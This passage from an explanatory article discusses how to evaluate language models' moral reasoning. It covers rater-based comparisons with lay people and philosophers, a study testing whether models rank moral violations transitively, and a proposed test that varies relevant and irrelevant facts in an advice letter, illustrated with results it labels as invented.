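| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
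| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did significantly worse than the lay people at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the lay people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the lay people at identifying what other information it needed.

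So the first premise of the argument that high ratings reflect moral reasoning can be false when the cases change. An evaluator who used only the published cases would have concluded that every model was at least as good as ordinary people at spotting what matters.

The cause of the reversal is less clear. The researchers attribute it to the irrelevant facts in the second set of cases, but those cases were also new to the models and free of moral cue words. The experiment had a new group of lay writers, and its raters were mostly British instead of mostly North American. To isolate the effect of the irrelevant facts, the researchers would need to write each new case twice, once with those facts and once without. GPT-4o had also rewritten the cases before competing on them, which might have helped it.

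The reliance on raters is a bigger problem, because the test still measures perceived quality, only with better questions. On average, 72% of the raters of a given comparison chose the more popular answer in the first experiment, and 73% did in the second. The researchers call this good consistency, but with roughly 8 to 12 raters per comparison, random choices would put an average of about 61% to 64% of raters on the more popular side.

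The philosophers' answers did no better than the lay people's on any task, which the researchers had not expected. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday cases, or they may have one that the raters couldn't see. The researchers also probably narrowed the gap by using the best of several lay answers to each case. Having a panel of philosophers rate the same pairs would help show whether the lay raters missed an advantage. If they did, they could just as easily miss a model's shortcomings.

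The researchers acknowledge that style may have influenced the choices, and that a poor answer on the first task could make later answers worse. A model that overlooks the theft in the café letter can't weigh it properly, however good it is at weighing. They suggest giving every system the same inputs at each stage. A model that missed the theft but weighed it sensibly once told about it would then need help only with moral sensitivity.

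### Can models rank moral wrongs?

A test of consistency doesn't need raters. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for transitivity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. For example, if a model judges that whipping a pony is worse than faking a foul in a football match, and that faking the foul is worse than a coach celebrating with the team that has just beaten his own, it should also judge the whipping worse than the celebration. If it judges the celebration worse, no ranking of the three acts is consistent with all its choices.

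The researchers used seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They took one-sentence descriptions of violations from an existing collection and grouped them into six sets, ordered from most to least severe. Each set had one violation of each principle, which made 21 pairs. They gave five models every pair in both orders and asked for the number of the worse act. This produced 60 sets of choices (5 models × 6 levels of severity × 2 orders).

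A model's choice is a matter of probability, so the researchers read off the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next word. They then applied three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, applied weakly | Every pair favours the act higher in the ranking with a probability of at least 0.5 | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, applied firmly | The same, with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
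| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from drawing one of several consistent rankings at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

Under the mixture standard, a model should answer as if a random member of a panel were asked each time. Members may disagree, but each has a consistent ranking. If they all rank the whipping above the foul and the foul above the celebration, they must all rank the whipping above the celebration. A model with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 for these pairs meets the weak standard but fails the mixture standard, because the first two probabilities minus the third equal 1.5 and can't exceed 1. Seven acts involve further conditions, so the researchers checked each set against all 5,040 possible rankings.

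Meeting the weak standard in 36 of 60 sets is evidence of considerable consistency, even if the number looks modest. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs follow a ranking, so a model that chose at random would succeed about once in 400 sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the firm one in 6. Even a careful judge might not meet the firm standard. In one set, human raters had given three of the acts the same average score for wrongness, and nobody should be 90% certain which of those is worst.

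Changing the order of the two acts disrupted the rankings more. In 26 of 30 comparisons, it changed the ranking or which choices were inconsistent with it. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the most wrong act in its set with one order, but as less wrong than a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team with the other. A near-tie can't explain this, since human raters had scored the squirrel 3.2 out of 5 for wrongness and the bake sale 1.9, but position could. If the prompts kept the seven principles in a fixed order, a model that always picked the first act would follow a perfectly consistent ranking, which would reverse when the order changed.

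Averaging concealed these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share a stable hierarchy, with physical harm ranked worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. An evaluator who averages over wordings before checking for consistency may therefore credit a model with a moral outlook that it showed in no single set of choices. The shared hierarchy may also reflect severity rather than principles, because the examples of physical harm were more severe than the examples of disloyalty in every set.

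The researchers describe transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing values, since a model that ranked the acts by the length of their descriptions would also be transitive. They also hold that nobody should credit a model with moral weighing if no ranking fits its choices. That goes a little too far, because the prompt forced a choice in every pair. Someone who thinks cruelty and disloyalty can't be compared on a single scale might answer such questions inconsistently and still weigh the considerations carefully in a real decision.

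The method also required the models to answer before reasoning, and it excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide the necessary probabilities. People who ask for advice usually get several paragraphs, often from a model that has reasoned first. The study therefore measures models' immediate reactions more than their considered advice. Repeating it with free-text answers and reasoning turned on would show whether deliberation makes the rankings more stable.

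### Changing one fact at a time

The roadmap's proposal to vary relevant and irrelevant details is easier to apply to ordinary advice. A team could use the original café letter and two variants. One variant adds a relevant detail, "My sister's accountant will hold the money and sign every payment, and Daniel will only cook." The other adds an irrelevant one, "Daniel has tattoos up to his chin."

The sentence about the accountant is dull but matters a great deal, because Daniel would no longer be in a position to take the money. The vivid sentence about the tattoos is irrelevant. This combination would probably mislead a model that reacts to whatever sounds suspicious, so it is a harder test than changing the day of the week. Each new version adds one sentence, so length is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

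Suppose the team asks three models for 100 answers to each version and counts how many recommend telling the sister. These are invented results:

| Model | Original | Accountant | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 71 |
| B | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| C | 70 | 66 | 92 |

Model A responds as a competent model should. When the risk falls, it recommends telling her in far fewer of its replies, and the tattoos don't affect its advice. Model B may be repeating a general rule about secrets. Model C responds to the wrong fact. The three models look identical on the original letter alone, and raters might like their replies equally well.

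Model B's unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a failure, because an adviser who thinks the sister has a right to know about any partner's past could reasonably keep the same verdict when an accountant takes over the money. The team should therefore read each model's reasons for its verdict on the original letter. If model B's reason was that Daniel would be handling the sister's savings, its verdict should have weakened once the accountant took over, so that reason apparently had little to do with the verdict. If its reason was her right to know, its answers are consistent. The team can make this check without deciding whether the writer should tell her sister.

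The team also needs many letters. With 100 answers per version, the margin of error on model A's one-point change for the tattoos is about 13 points, so the test could miss a modest prejudice. A model could also do well on one letter by luck, or because it had learned from similar stories that accountants make investments safer. Success on 50 unfamiliar letters, each with different relevant and irrelevant facts, would be much harder to explain in either of these ways.

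People would not get perfect scores either. Wasson and colleagues cite studies in which people's moral judgements changed with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question, and they consider it an open question whether these effects are larger in models. They didn't test their own pairs on people, so the order effects they found can't show that models are less consistent than humans.

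A team can avoid this gap by also giving the three letters to people. Each person should read only one version, because someone who saw two would notice the added sentence and guess its purpose. The team should compare how far the answers shift between versions and ignore the starting levels, because disagreement between people differs from variation in one model's answers.

Suppose the accountant lowers the share of people who would tell her from 65% to 40%, and the tattoos raise it to 73%. Model A would then be more responsive than people to the accountant, which matters, and less responsive to the tattoos, which don't. A fourth model that shifted by 25 points for the accountant and 8 for the tattoos would match people exactly. Its judgement on this letter could reasonably be called human-level, even though it would still advise some writers to expose Daniel because of his tattoos.
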